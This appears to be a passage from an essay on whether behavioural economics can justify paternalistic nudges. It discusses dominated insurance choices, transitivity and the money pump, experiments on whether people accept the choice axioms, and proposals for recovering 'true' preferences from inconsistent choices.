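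Zhu's main example is smoking. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts could be following a consistent plan after weighing the pleasure of smoking against its future harms. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2004 that cues, such as the sight of a cigarette, can temporarily reduce the influence of a smoker's long-run concerns. According to Zhu, the two accounts can predict the same choices by teenagers who start smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and even the same statements about wanting to stop, in which case neither surveys nor sales records could distinguish them.

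A brain measurement might distinguish the two accounts, because they imply different patterns of surprise for the same choices. When a reward is better or worse than expected, certain brain cells that release dopamine become more or less active, and many neuroscientists think this activity signals the size of the surprise to the rest of the brain. Researchers would first have to show that the signal means the same thing when somebody buys cigarettes as it does in the simple learning tasks where they discovered it. They have not done this for teenage smokers, so Zhu regards the test as possible in principle but not yet carried out.

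Suppose they succeeded, and found that the sight of a cigarette halves the weight a smoker gives to her long-run concerns. That would be an excellent explanation, because it would identify a process, predict that she will smoke less where she sees fewer cigarettes, and perhaps account for overeating too. But it would not show that she is making a mistake when she smokes. That conclusion also requires the premise that her long-run concerns are the ones that count, which the scan cannot establish because it records both the craving and the long-run concern as brain activity. Zhu shows within a formal model that no data of any kind, from choices or from brains, can identify the standard of welfare.

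Governments already choose such standards without looking at brains. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 will stop shops from ever selling tobacco to people born after a certain date. Officials assessed the law without using brain measurements, counting its benefits mainly in health and valuing each additional year of healthy life at £70,000. Better evidence about craving could have improved their explanation of why teenagers start to smoke, but it could not have settled whether to judge the law by the years of life it saves, by what smokers say they want when they are calm, or by what they buy.

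## Whether departing from the axioms is an error

A smoker who believes that low-tar cigarettes are harmless is mistaken, and we can know this without a brain scan or a theory of welfare. It is much harder to say whether she would be mistaken to keep smoking once she knew the risks. The employer who wants to enrol her staff in a pension plan faces the same difficulty in defending premise 2 of her argument, that people's departures from the rational-choice model are errors by their own standards.

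The strength of the evidence for that premise depends on the kind of error. Some people act on false beliefs. Others choose a dominated option, one that leaves them worse off than another available option however things turn out. Still others merely make choices that conflict with one another, as in the Allais problem.

### Electricity bills and health plans

Suppose a woman wants the cheaper of two electricity companies' tariffs. The first company charges 50p a day plus 22p a unit of electricity, and the second charges 20p a day plus 27p a unit. She chooses the second because its daily charge is less than half the first's. She uses 3,000 units a year, so she pays £883 instead of £842.50. The second tariff is cheaper only for people who use fewer than 2,190 units a year. Discounts and exit fees can make the comparison harder.

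She has a false belief about her own bill, and would presumably change company if someone showed her the sums. An adviser who has her meter readings and knows she wants to pay less can identify the error without deciding how she ought to live. But he has to be right about what she wants. If she chose the second company because it buys its power from wind farms, she may think the extra £40.50 is worth paying.

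An observer needs to know even less about the chooser when the choice is dominated. In *Evaluating Health Insurance Decisions*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied nearly 24,000 employees of an American firm who chose from a large menu of health plans that differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical bills the employee had to pay. The firm had priced nearly every low-deductible plan so that its extra premium, compared with an otherwise identical high-deductible plan, was more than the lower deductible could ever save.

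Suppose that cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $750 adds $500 to the yearly premium. In a year without medical bills, the employee with the lower deductible is $500 worse off. In a year with heavy bills, she saves $250 on the deductible but is still $250 worse off. The driver who paid $15 extra for a lower deductible on her car insurance would come out ahead after a bad accident, but this employee never does. If only the money matters to her, neither her forecast of her health nor any degree of caution can explain her choice.

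A majority of the employees chose dominated plans, and they overspent by about 24 per cent of their premiums. The size of the menu was not the main reason. In experiments reported by Bhargava (2015), most people still chose dominated plans from a menu of just four, which differed only in deductible and price. Most could not work out basic differences in value between plans. They seem to have picked a deductible that suited their view of their own health and their tolerance for risk, without comparing what the plans cost.

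An employee with no savings could have a reason to prefer the low deductible, since she might find it easier to pay a higher premium each month than to come up with $1,000 at short notice. But to choose the plan for that reason, she would have to understand what she was giving up, and few people in these experiments did.

Many other firms have offered similar plans. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, examined firms that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year. Liu and Sydnor suggest this can happen unintentionally. People who expect large bills tend to choose low deductibles, which makes those plans expensive to run, and employers pass the difference on to whoever enrols in them.

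Similarly, *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) notes that many employees pass up pension contributions that their employer would have made to match their own. A thirty-year-old who needs her wages for rent may be right to do this, because she might have to pay a penalty to withdraw the money before she retires. For an older colleague who could withdraw it at once without a penalty, contributing would cost almost nothing, so turning down the match comes very close to a dominated choice.

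### Better odds and worse luck

Economists also use "dominance" in a weaker sense, to compare the odds of two gambles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives the following example, where each column is one way a random draw can turn out.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

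In 1992, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 90 people a choice between two gambles. Both gave a 20 per cent chance of £10, but the first also gave a 42 per cent chance of £3, and the second only a 38 per cent chance of £3. Choosing the second looks like a plain mistake because the first has better odds, yet 42 per cent of the participants chose the second.

Some may have misread the table. But someone who hates regret could have a reason for choosing the second gamble. If she takes the first and the draw lands in the last column, she gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. The employee with the low deductible can't appeal to regret, because she will never be glad she paid for it. The case for calling a choice an error is therefore much stronger when the alternative would have been better whatever happened than when it only had better odds.

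### The money pump

Regret can also make people's preferences run in a circle. Herweg and colleagues describe three more gambles:

| | 40% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Given three gambles, A, B and C, some people choose B over A because with A they might get €5 when they could have had €14. They choose C over B because with B they might get €3 when they could have had €9. But they choose A over C because with C they might miss €24. In an experiment with these amounts halved and in pounds, 21 of 100 people made all three choices, which together violate transitivity.

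The standard argument that this is irrational is called the money pump. Suppose someone has all three preferences and would pay 50 cents to exchange any of the gambles for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a trader offers her B for A and 50 cents, then C for B and another 50 cents, and finally A for C and a third 50 cents. She accepts each offer, so she ends up with A again and is €1.50 poorer. After ten rounds she has paid €15, which is more than the €12.60 that A pays on average. Proponents of the argument conclude that nobody should have preferences that allow this, because nobody wants to lose money in this way.

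An obvious reply is that she would notice. Most people would stop trading after a round or two, and no real trader makes a living this way. Sugden adds that if people could be exploited so easily, rival traders would undercut each other until the swaps cost almost nothing. A defender of transitivity can answer that she escapes only by refusing a swap she claims to want, so her preferences are a poor guide to action even if she has the sense to ignore them.

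That answer works well against somebody who simply prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, but less well against the person who hates regret. She prefers B to A when those are her only options. Once she realises that the trader will also offer her C, she is choosing among three gambles, and she may rank them differently because she has more to regret. She can then choose one and keep it without going against any preference she actually has.

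If inconsistency were as harmful as the money pump suggests, inconsistent people should be noticeably worse off. Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for research on this in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) and found little evidence that violating the axioms harms people. This doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless, since few researchers had tried to measure the harm, but it does put the burden of proof on those who call inconsistency an error because of its consequences.

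Consistency doesn't protect people from loss, either. An employee who chooses the same dominated health plan every year satisfies transitivity, but on the figures above she loses between $250 and $500 each time. A colleague who switches between that plan and the better one for no reason is less consistent but better off.

### Dividing money equally

Gigerenzer proposes a different standard, ecological rationality. On this view, a decision rule is rational if it serves a person's goals well in the environment where she uses it, whether or not the resulting choices obey the axioms.

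Some pension savers divide their money equally among the funds on offer. If the plan has one share fund and one bond fund, they put half into shares. If the employer adds two more share funds, they put three-quarters into shares. The risk they take then depends on the mix of funds the employer offers, which is hard to reconcile with a settled view about investments.

The rule can nevertheless work well. Imagine two funds that both return 5 per cent a year on average, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and whose good and bad years are unrelated. By luck, one has averaged 8 per cent over the past decade and the other 2 per cent. An investor who puts everything into the first fund because of its record can still expect only 5 per cent. Someone who splits her money equally can expect the same return with a standard deviation of only about 14 points, because a bad year for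 one fund is often an ordinary year for the other. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of market data and found that none was consistently better.

The rule works badly in other settings. If the two funds hold the same shares but one charges 0.1 per cent a year and the other 1.5 per cent, a saver who splits $10,000 evenly between them pays $80 a year in fees instead of the $10 she would pay in the cheaper fund. The employees who picked a deductible to suit their health had a similar problem. Their shortcut would have been reasonable if the firm had priced low deductibles to be worth buying for people with large medical bills.

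Gigerenzer's standard explains why an inconsistent saver may be doing nothing wrong, and also why a planner should sometimes worry about her. But we can apply it only when we know what someone is trying to achieve. We can judge a pension saver's choices by their returns and fees. A cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front and fruit otherwise may have no goal we could use to decide which choice was the mistake.

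### Preferences that people have not settled

Mario Rizzo, whom Sunstein counts among the antipaternalists, and his co-author Glen Whitman think that such a customer may not have made a mistake. They argue that economists adopted the axioms because they made models easier to build, and that behavioural economists then wrongly treated them as a test of whether people choose well. Whitman and Rizzo (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, compare this to the joke about a man who drops his keys in the bushes but looks for them under a lamp post because the light is better there. Researchers can easily observe that someone chose A on Monday and B on Tuesday, but not the reasons they would need to know to judge whether she made a mistake.

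Savage, however, defended his axiom as a principle he wanted to live by. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais, too, was concerned with "the rational man" when he devised his gambles, and meant them as an argument about how people should choose. An axiom that economists adopted for convenience could still turn out to be a good one. But convenience is no reason for anyone else to obey it, so a planner who calls a violation an error needs another kind of argument.

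Rizzo and Whitman propose "inclusive rationality" as an alternative to the axioms: the purposeful pursuit of one's own ends within the limits of one's knowledge and circumstances. Someone rational in this sense may have firm preferences about some things and unsettled ones about others. In Whitman's example, a person's preferences among pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti may be circular, although she definitely prefers all three to sushi. That is enough for her to avoid the sushi restaurant, and ranking the other three might not be worth her time.

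The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects that without a consistent ranking of the relevant options, we cannot say whether a person has got what she values. Whitman and Rizzo reply that this is a problem for the economist who wants to judge her, and need not be a problem for her. Their reply seems right for a choice about dinner, but it is less convincing for Thomas, the patient who agreed to an operation after hearing about its benefits and changed his mind after reading about its risks. Thomas presumably wants to know which decision is better for him, and his unsettled preferences make that hard for both him and his doctor to judge.

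The economist Bryan Caplan objected that if inclusive rationality allows for circular preferences, changes of mind and untrue beliefs, it is unclear what behaviour could count against it. He asked for a concrete example. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman answer that inclusive rationality is a research programme, meant to generate hypotheses that researchers can test. Researchers can study whether people learn from experience, whether they arrange their surroundings to control their own behaviour, and whether these methods work. If enough of the hypotheses failed, economists would have reason to abandon the programme.

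They also offer opioid addiction as a tentative example. Many people may start taking opioids for sensible reasons, but addiction could gradually take away their ability to manage their behaviour. Evidence that addicts rarely use the usual methods of self-control, or that these methods fail them much more often than they fail other people, would suggest that addicts are not rational even in the inclusive sense.

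This partly answers Caplan, because it describes evidence that somebody could collect. But Rizzo and Whitman use inclusive rationality for more than generating hypotheses. They say policymakers should presume that people are rational in this sense, because presuming the opposite would threaten liberty. This presumption assigns the burden of proof and depends on how much we value liberty, so psychologists' successful tests of some related hypotheses don't establish it.

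Whitman and Rizzo call themselves "agnostics" about whether people choose well, because they lack proof of irrationality. An agnostic can reasonably tell the employer that she has not shown her recruits to be mistaken, but not that they are choosing well or that a different default would make them worse off. An agnostic should also accept good evidence of mistakes, such as employees being unable to tell that a plan costs more than it could save.

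### Asking people which they would give up

Researchers can ask people whether they want to obey the axioms, rather than argue about whether they ought to. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They presented six axioms as rules, using coloured circles to stand for gambles. For transitivity, a participant who chose A over B and B over C could accept the rule, which would give her A over C, or choose between A and C herself. Her decision could determine her payment, so she had a reason to accept the rule only if she was happy to follow it.

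About 85 per cent of participants accepted each axiom. To check that people were not just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each one, such as a rule that would choose C over A in the same case. Only about 10 per cent accepted these. Participants then faced 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had selected because they expected many violations. People broke an axiom 30 per cent of the time if they had accepted it and 24 per cent of the time if they had not. This difference could easily be chance, so wanting to follow an axiom apparently does not help people to do so.

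Finally, the researchers showed each participant any rule she had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and explained the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47 per cent of the 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. The results varied a good deal from one axiom to another:

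| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Consistency here means making the same choice when the same pair of gambles comes up again. "Irrelevant alternatives" means that someone who picks a gamble from a set of three would still pick it if one of the others were missing. Branch independence means that replacing one shared part of the gambles with another should not affect the choice, which is the principle behind Savage's covered column. Independence, as Nielsen and Rehbeck define it, means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is better. Dominance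 here is the weaker kind, which concerns only the odds.

The study gives premise 2 some real support. Many people who broke transitivity, or whose choice depended on an irrelevant third option, decided on reflection that they had made a mistake, and hardly any gave up the rule. They were free to keep both the rule and the choice that broke it. They had also accepted the rule before they saw their own choices, which makes it less likely that they were deferring to an experimenter who had pointed out the inconsistency.

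The support for independence is much weaker. Participants left nearly half of the conflicts as they were, and tiredness or confusion could explain some of that. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people. Participants who had accepted independence and broken it changed their choices 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as those who had accepted and broken its opposite, a rule designed to be unappealing. Some of them may therefore have been deferring to whichever rule was on the screen. People who did badly on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices than to drop independence, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either.

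Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They agree that people want to follow the axioms, but they find good evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, not for the other four axioms. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out.

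Herweg and colleagues changed the procedure and got nearly the opposite result. They thought the absurd rules had made the axioms look better by comparison, and that bare lists of prizes and probabilities had hidden the reasons for breaking the axioms. So they left out the absurd rules, called the remaining rules "choice assistants", and used tables like the ones above, which show what people might regret. They also let all 237 participants in the main experiment reconsider everything, including people who had never accepted the axiom in question.

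Acceptance fell to 61 per cent on average, and to 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, 70 per cent were intentional. The share was 73 per cent for transitivity and 91 per cent for branch independence. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations only for dominance.

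Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from whom they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider an axiom only if they had accepted it at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the share of violations they call intentional fell to 43 per cent for transitivity and 63 per cent for branch independence. Leaving out everyone who rejects an axiom is bound to make it look more popular. But about 70 per cent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional came from people who had rejected the axiom at the start and did not change their minds. Some had presumably thought about it and disagreed, while others may not have understood the coloured circles or bothered to revise anything.

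So Savage and Allais both have followers, and neither experiment shows that either was right. A principle can be sound even if many people reject it, and most people can accept a principle that they would drop if they saw its consequences more clearly. But premise 2 concerns errors by people's own standards, so their considered opinion matters more here than whether the axiom is sound. A planner has some grounds for saying that people who violate transitivity would often like to correct themselves, but many people who violate independence would disagree if she said the same about them.

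Both experiments used gambles for modest sums, and people might think harder about a pension. The economists Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball surveyed people about investing for retirement. They presented what was in effect the same decision in different ways, then pointed out where the answers conflicted. People tended to revise their answers in line with the axioms. An employer could similarly show a recruit that her choices on two forms conflict. If she says she made a mistake, she can also say which form is right, which the employer can't work out from the conflict alone.

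### Caution as a goal or a mistake

Even if everyone accepted the axioms behind expected utility, a planner would still have to decide what to do about cautious people. In *Merely Means Paternalist* (2023), the philosopher Johanna Thoma examines one proposal. She starts by distinguishing people's ends, which they value for their own sake, from the means they use to pursue them. Many economists who dislike paternalism are willing to correct people's choice of means, as long as the ends remain their own.

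Prospect theory seems to offer a way to work out what someone would have chosen without error. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using it to estimate how much a person values each outcome, and then calculating expected utility from those values and the true probabilities. The calculation leaves out loss aversion and decision weights, which they regard as biases. If they are right, a planner who finds someone's choices inconsistent can still infer what she wants from the estimated values.

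On average, the Zurich subjects would have exchanged a 95 per cent chance of 20 francs for 15.16 francs. Nearly all their caution came from the decision weights. Without those weights, but with their α of 1.056, the lottery is worth 20 × 0.95^(1/1.056), or about 19.05 francs. A typical subject would therefore have accepted 17 francs for it, but a planner who followed the proposal would have refused that offer on her behalf.

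Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she still thinks the planner would be overreaching. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he already has. He is indifferent between 45 cookies for certain and a coin flip for 100 or none. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but won't give up the coin flip for fewer than 50. They have the same ends, but he is less willing to risk going without, and it is hard to see why that should be irrational.

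Both cousins can obey the axioms. An economist could represent her with a utility of x for x cookies and him with a utility of x^0.868, because 45^0.868 is half of 100^0.868. The lower exponent would represent his attitude to risk, and would not mean that he enjoys the hundredth cookie less than the first. Expected utility theory therefore leaves people some freedom in how much risk they take in pursuing what they value, and a planner who makes the Cookie Monster choose as his cousin does is not correcting an error. Thoma compares this to forcing a traveller to take the right-hand road when the left-hand road, which he prefers, would get him there just as well.

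Unlike the Cookie Monster, the Zurich subjects did violate expected utility, so if it is the right standard, they made some mistake. But not all of their caution was necessarily a mistake. Had they corrected their own choices, some of them might have stayed cautious in a consistent way. Thoma suggests that if a planner has to intervene at all, he should look for the version of expected utility closest to the choices people actually made. This would preserve much more of their caution, though not all of their choices, since they were also bold about a 5 per cent chance of winning.

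She also doubts that prospect theory reliably identifies people's ends. Somebody may enjoy the thrill of a gamble or hate the anxiety of waiting for the result, and care about these feelings for their own sake. Loss aversion is ambiguous in the same way. One person may mind losing $100 twice as much as she would enjoy gaining it, while another cares equally about the loss and the gain but reacts badly to the word "loss". If they make the same choices, an economist will estimate the same λ for both, and the proposal will remove it for both, though only the second has reason to want it removed.

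A 2007 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui and his colleagues provides some evidence on the other side. They reported that values estimated with prospect theory matched people's judgements about how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. We should expect this if the theory separates what people want from how they react to risk. But as Thoma points out, the study covered only gambles with two outcomes, both gains, so it provides no evidence about loss aversion.

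Whether someone's caution is an error therefore depends on its cause. If she has misjudged the prize, she has a false belief, like the woman with the wrong electricity tariff. If she understands the gamble, her caution may be part of what she wants, or a reasonable way of pursuing it. Bernheim and colleagues' experiment with the table suggests that this is common.

A planner could find out more by explaining to people how their choices conflict and asking how they would like to resolve the conflict. Thoma thinks this is the only way to know, but she also observes that people who have answered that question hardly need a planner to choose for them.

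## Whether true preferences can be recovered from inconsistent choices

An employer who sets a default for thousands of people can seldom ask each of them how to resolve their conflicting choices. She still relies on premise 3, that a planner can tell what people would choose if they made no errors. She usually has to infer this from choices that may contain errors.

Many behavioural economists think a person's true preferences can be recovered from inconsistent choices. They treat these choices as a mixture of what the person wants and the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and they try to remove the mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Purified preferences are the ones a person would supposedly act on if she made no errors of reasoning.

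The method works well in a case that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin analysed. Suppose a man will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. After three heads in a row he will pay only 40 cents, because he thinks tails is due. If he cares only about the average payout, we can infer from his price that he now puts the chance of heads at 40 per cent. The true chance is still 50 per cent, so a planner can correct for his mistake and infer that he would pay 50 cents if he understood the odds. The economist Douglas Bernheim points out that this works only when we know the true probabilities and the man doesn't care about heads or tails for their own sake. The method can't establish what a mug is worth to somebody, because we have no similar fact to check their valuation against.

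### An agent inside a shell

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who use purification reason as if a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences lived inside a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent information and carries out its decisions, but does both badly, so the person often fails to do what the agent wants. Nobody takes this picture literally, but Infante and colleagues object that economists assume a hidden capacity for consistent judgement without any psychological evidence for it.

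In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, when choosing in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than when choosing just after lunch. Hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is, and people who have just eaten pay less. Attention explains both choices equally well, so calling one of them an error adds nothing to the explanation.

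The distinction psychologists draw between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking may not support the idea of an inner agent. Kahneman says people use slow thinking when fast thinking runs into difficulty. If slow thinking developed to help with particular problems, we have no reason to expect that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

Thaler and Sunstein sometimes appeal to what people would choose with perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard by imagining SuperReasoner, who has all these powers but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from those facts alone how much enjoyment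 would make up for a given loss of health. If his values don't settle that either, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error.

A woman might know how often she would use a mug, what it would sell for and what else she could buy with the money, and still have no reason to value it at $7.12 rather than $3.12. A planner who corrected all her errors would still not find the right figure, because there would not be one. Infante and colleagues argue that even if a perfectly rational person had to settle on a figure, she might have to choose it arbitrarily, and a planner cannot discover an arbitrary choice that an imaginary person would have made.

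They also criticise the proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker to remove decision weights from people's valuations, which treats people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. Savage's gambles come with stated probabilities. Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 would presumably answer 1 per cent if asked for the chance of getting nothing from Gamble 2, so she doesn't hold the false belief that her choices suggest.

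Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of such methods. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey were inconsistent. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit expected utility theory because she needs some consistent basis for her decision. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single address to a job seeker with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where the job seeker really lives.

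### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied in 2016 that we can identify some purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these facts were enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so Joe makes a mistake by his own standards when he chooses the cake.

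Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about life's small pleasures, and he thinks people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that this is a time for pleasure. Later, he looks at his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to eat fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. To conclude that he really prefers fruit, we have to decide that Joe at the mirror is right and Joe in the cafeteria is wrong. We could ask him which of the two is his true self, but his answer may depend on where we ask him.

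Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that decades of research cast doubt on whether a neutral presentation exists. Two ways of asking can give opposite answers even when neither is obviously biased. For example, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet when asked to value each separately.

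Infante and colleagues' answer to Hausman is convincing about Joe, whose reasons are evenly balanced, but less convincing about a smoker whose wish to quit wavers only when someone offers her a cigarette. They themselves accept that a model with two competing systems may be a reasonable way to represent a drug user who repeatedly tries to stop and fails.

### The nearest consistent person

If purified preferences don't belong to an inner agent, a defender still has to explain what they are. Philosophers such as John Broome distinguish reasoning correctly from structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together. Someone who believes both that it is Tuesday and that it isn't lacks structural rationality, however she came by those beliefs. A defender can define a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise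 as close as possible to her own. This definition doesn't require a hidden process of reasoning.

If the simpler Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose fruit to do so and still intends to choose cake, his attitudes conflict. Dropping the intention to choose cake is a smaller change than dropping his concern for his health, so the smallest change that makes him consistent leads him to choose fruit. This supports Hausman's view of the case.

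The mug is harder. Suppose a woman values it at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. To be consistent, she needs a single value, v, for both situations. If we measure the change by adding the two adjustments, then for any v between her two figures the total is:

(7.12 − v) + (v − 3.12) = 4.00

Every value in the range is therefore equally close to her actual attitudes. If we square the adjustments before adding them, the midpoint, $5.12, is closest, with a total of 8 compared with 16 at either end. Consistency alone doesn't determine which measure to use, so the planner's choice of measure would decide which value counts as her preference.

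A planner also needs a reason to care what an imaginary, more consistent version of the woman would want. One possible reason is that preferences are evidence of what makes a life go well, even though satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well, and consistent preferences are better evidence than inconsistent ones. That helps if a single consistent version is closest to the real woman. When several are equally close, the planner needs another way to choose between them, such as a view about what is good for people.

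### Rules of prudence

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's standard commits them to an inner rational agent, which he had denied in 2016. Since people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice, he thinks economists who claim to purify these preferences are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists". He still supports some nudges, but bases them on rules about what is good for most people.

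Hausman gives the example of a friend with borderline diabetes who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. He no longer tries to decide which of her preferences is the true one. He thinks the second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her. A cafeteria manager knows much less about his customers, but he can reason that fruit is healthier than mousse, that being healthier is good, and that eating mousse instead of fruit has no other generally important benefit. Hausman admits that most rules like these have not been rigorously tested, and he thinks they are a questionable basis for coercion. But he thinks they justify putting the fruit at the front, because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

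This is a more straightforward defence of many nudges, but it replaces premise 3 with the claim that the planner knows what usually makes people better off, not what they would choose without error. Joe could dispute that claim, since he counts the pleasure of eating cake as an important benefit. Hausman also concedes that his rules avoid the hard questions about what well-being consists of, an objection he credits to Sugden. The rules work best where hardly anyone would disagree, as with the words "Look right" painted on London streets to keep visitors from stepping in front of buses. They don't help with the mug, because there is no rule of prudence about what a mug is worth.

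### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim argued in 2016 that economists can measure welfare without assuming that true preferences exist. He thinks people probably weigh different parts of their experience only when they make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may change with the circumstances. If so, two conflicting choices may both express a person's honest judgement, and a planner has no reason to overrule either, though she can still learn something from the choices that agree.

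He and Antonio Rangel had already developed a method for this. The planner first decides which choices to admit as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, then define a relation, P*, between options:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If a woman never takes an orange when a pear or a banana is available, in any choice admitted as evidence and however the planner presented the options, both rank above the orange. If she sometimes takes the pear and sometimes the banana when she could have either, neither ranks above the other.

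Bernheim shows that P* is the only ranking that meets three conditions:

- It has no cycles, so every menu contains at least one option that no other option beats.
- It puts x above y whenever the person never takes y with x available.
- It never implies that an admitted choice was a mistake, because the planner should already have discarded the choices she could show to be mistaken.

Any ranking that respects consistent choices must include every pair that P* ranks. It can't include any other pair, because ranking x above y when the person once took y with x available would imply that her choice was a mistake. P* also has no cycles. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. Whatever she took from a menu of all three, a higher-ranked option would have been available, which contradicts the definition of P*. This step assumes that the admitted choices include at least one from that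 menu.

We can apply the method to the mug by treating the two medians as one woman's values, although they came from different groups of students.

| Money offered | Her choice as a seller | Her choice as a chooser | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.12 | Mug | Mug | Mug above money |
| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | Mug | Money | Undecided |
| More than $7.12 | Money | Money | Money above mug |

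A planner should give her the mug if the alternative is $2 and the money if it is $8. If it is $5, the method provides no answer. The undecided range is $4 wide, and it would be slightly wider if we also included the buyers' median of $2.87. A charity could still conclude that mugs costing $2.50 each are worth buying for people like her and that mugs costing $8 are not.

The same approach applies to the man who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100. If we count both the plan and the later choice, neither option ranks above the other. Many economists would count only the plan, because they regard the later choice as a failure of self-control. Bernheim objects that one could equally say people think too much when they plan and are happiest living in the moment. He wonders whether the economists who favour the plan are just "successful workaholics" who want everyone else to be like them.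 He makes an exception for drug addiction, because he thinks there is separate evidence that drugs disrupt how the brain learns to predict rewards.

The word "never" makes the method very cautious. If someone offered both fruit and cake every day takes fruit on 999 days and cake on one, the planner can't rank fruit above cake unless she has grounds for discarding the exception. Bernheim acknowledges that the method may decide little when people's choices vary a lot, but he thinks it is honest to admit this. Infante and colleagues called the criterion "rather unhelpful". Sugden repeated the phrase in a book but has since said that it was unfair.

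Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov used the method to study defaults in American pension plans, where employees act as if opting out were extremely costly. According to Bernheim, the best default depends little on whether we take this apparent cost at face value or attribute it to something like procrastination, because only the employees who opt out bear the cost, and on average they find opting out much less costly than those who stay do. The researchers could therefore reach useful conclusions without settling why defaults influence employees.

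### When to discard a choice

A planner can narrow the undecided range by discarding some choices, so it matters which ones she is allowed to discard. Discarding choices because they conflict with a person's true preferences would be circular, since she is using the choices to learn those preferences. Bernheim proposes treating a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information available, and would have chosen a different one had they understood.

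In his example, a woman called Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas and takes it. If she would take the red box after a second look, a planner should ignore her first choice. Regret alone doesn't show that she misunderstood what she was choosing. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may have changed her mind, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears, we know she misunderstood.

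The test applies to what people believe about their options, not to what they value. If Norma knows what apples and pears taste like and prefers apples, Bernheim sees no objective basis for correcting her, since someone who thinks she should prefer pears just has a different opinion about how to live.

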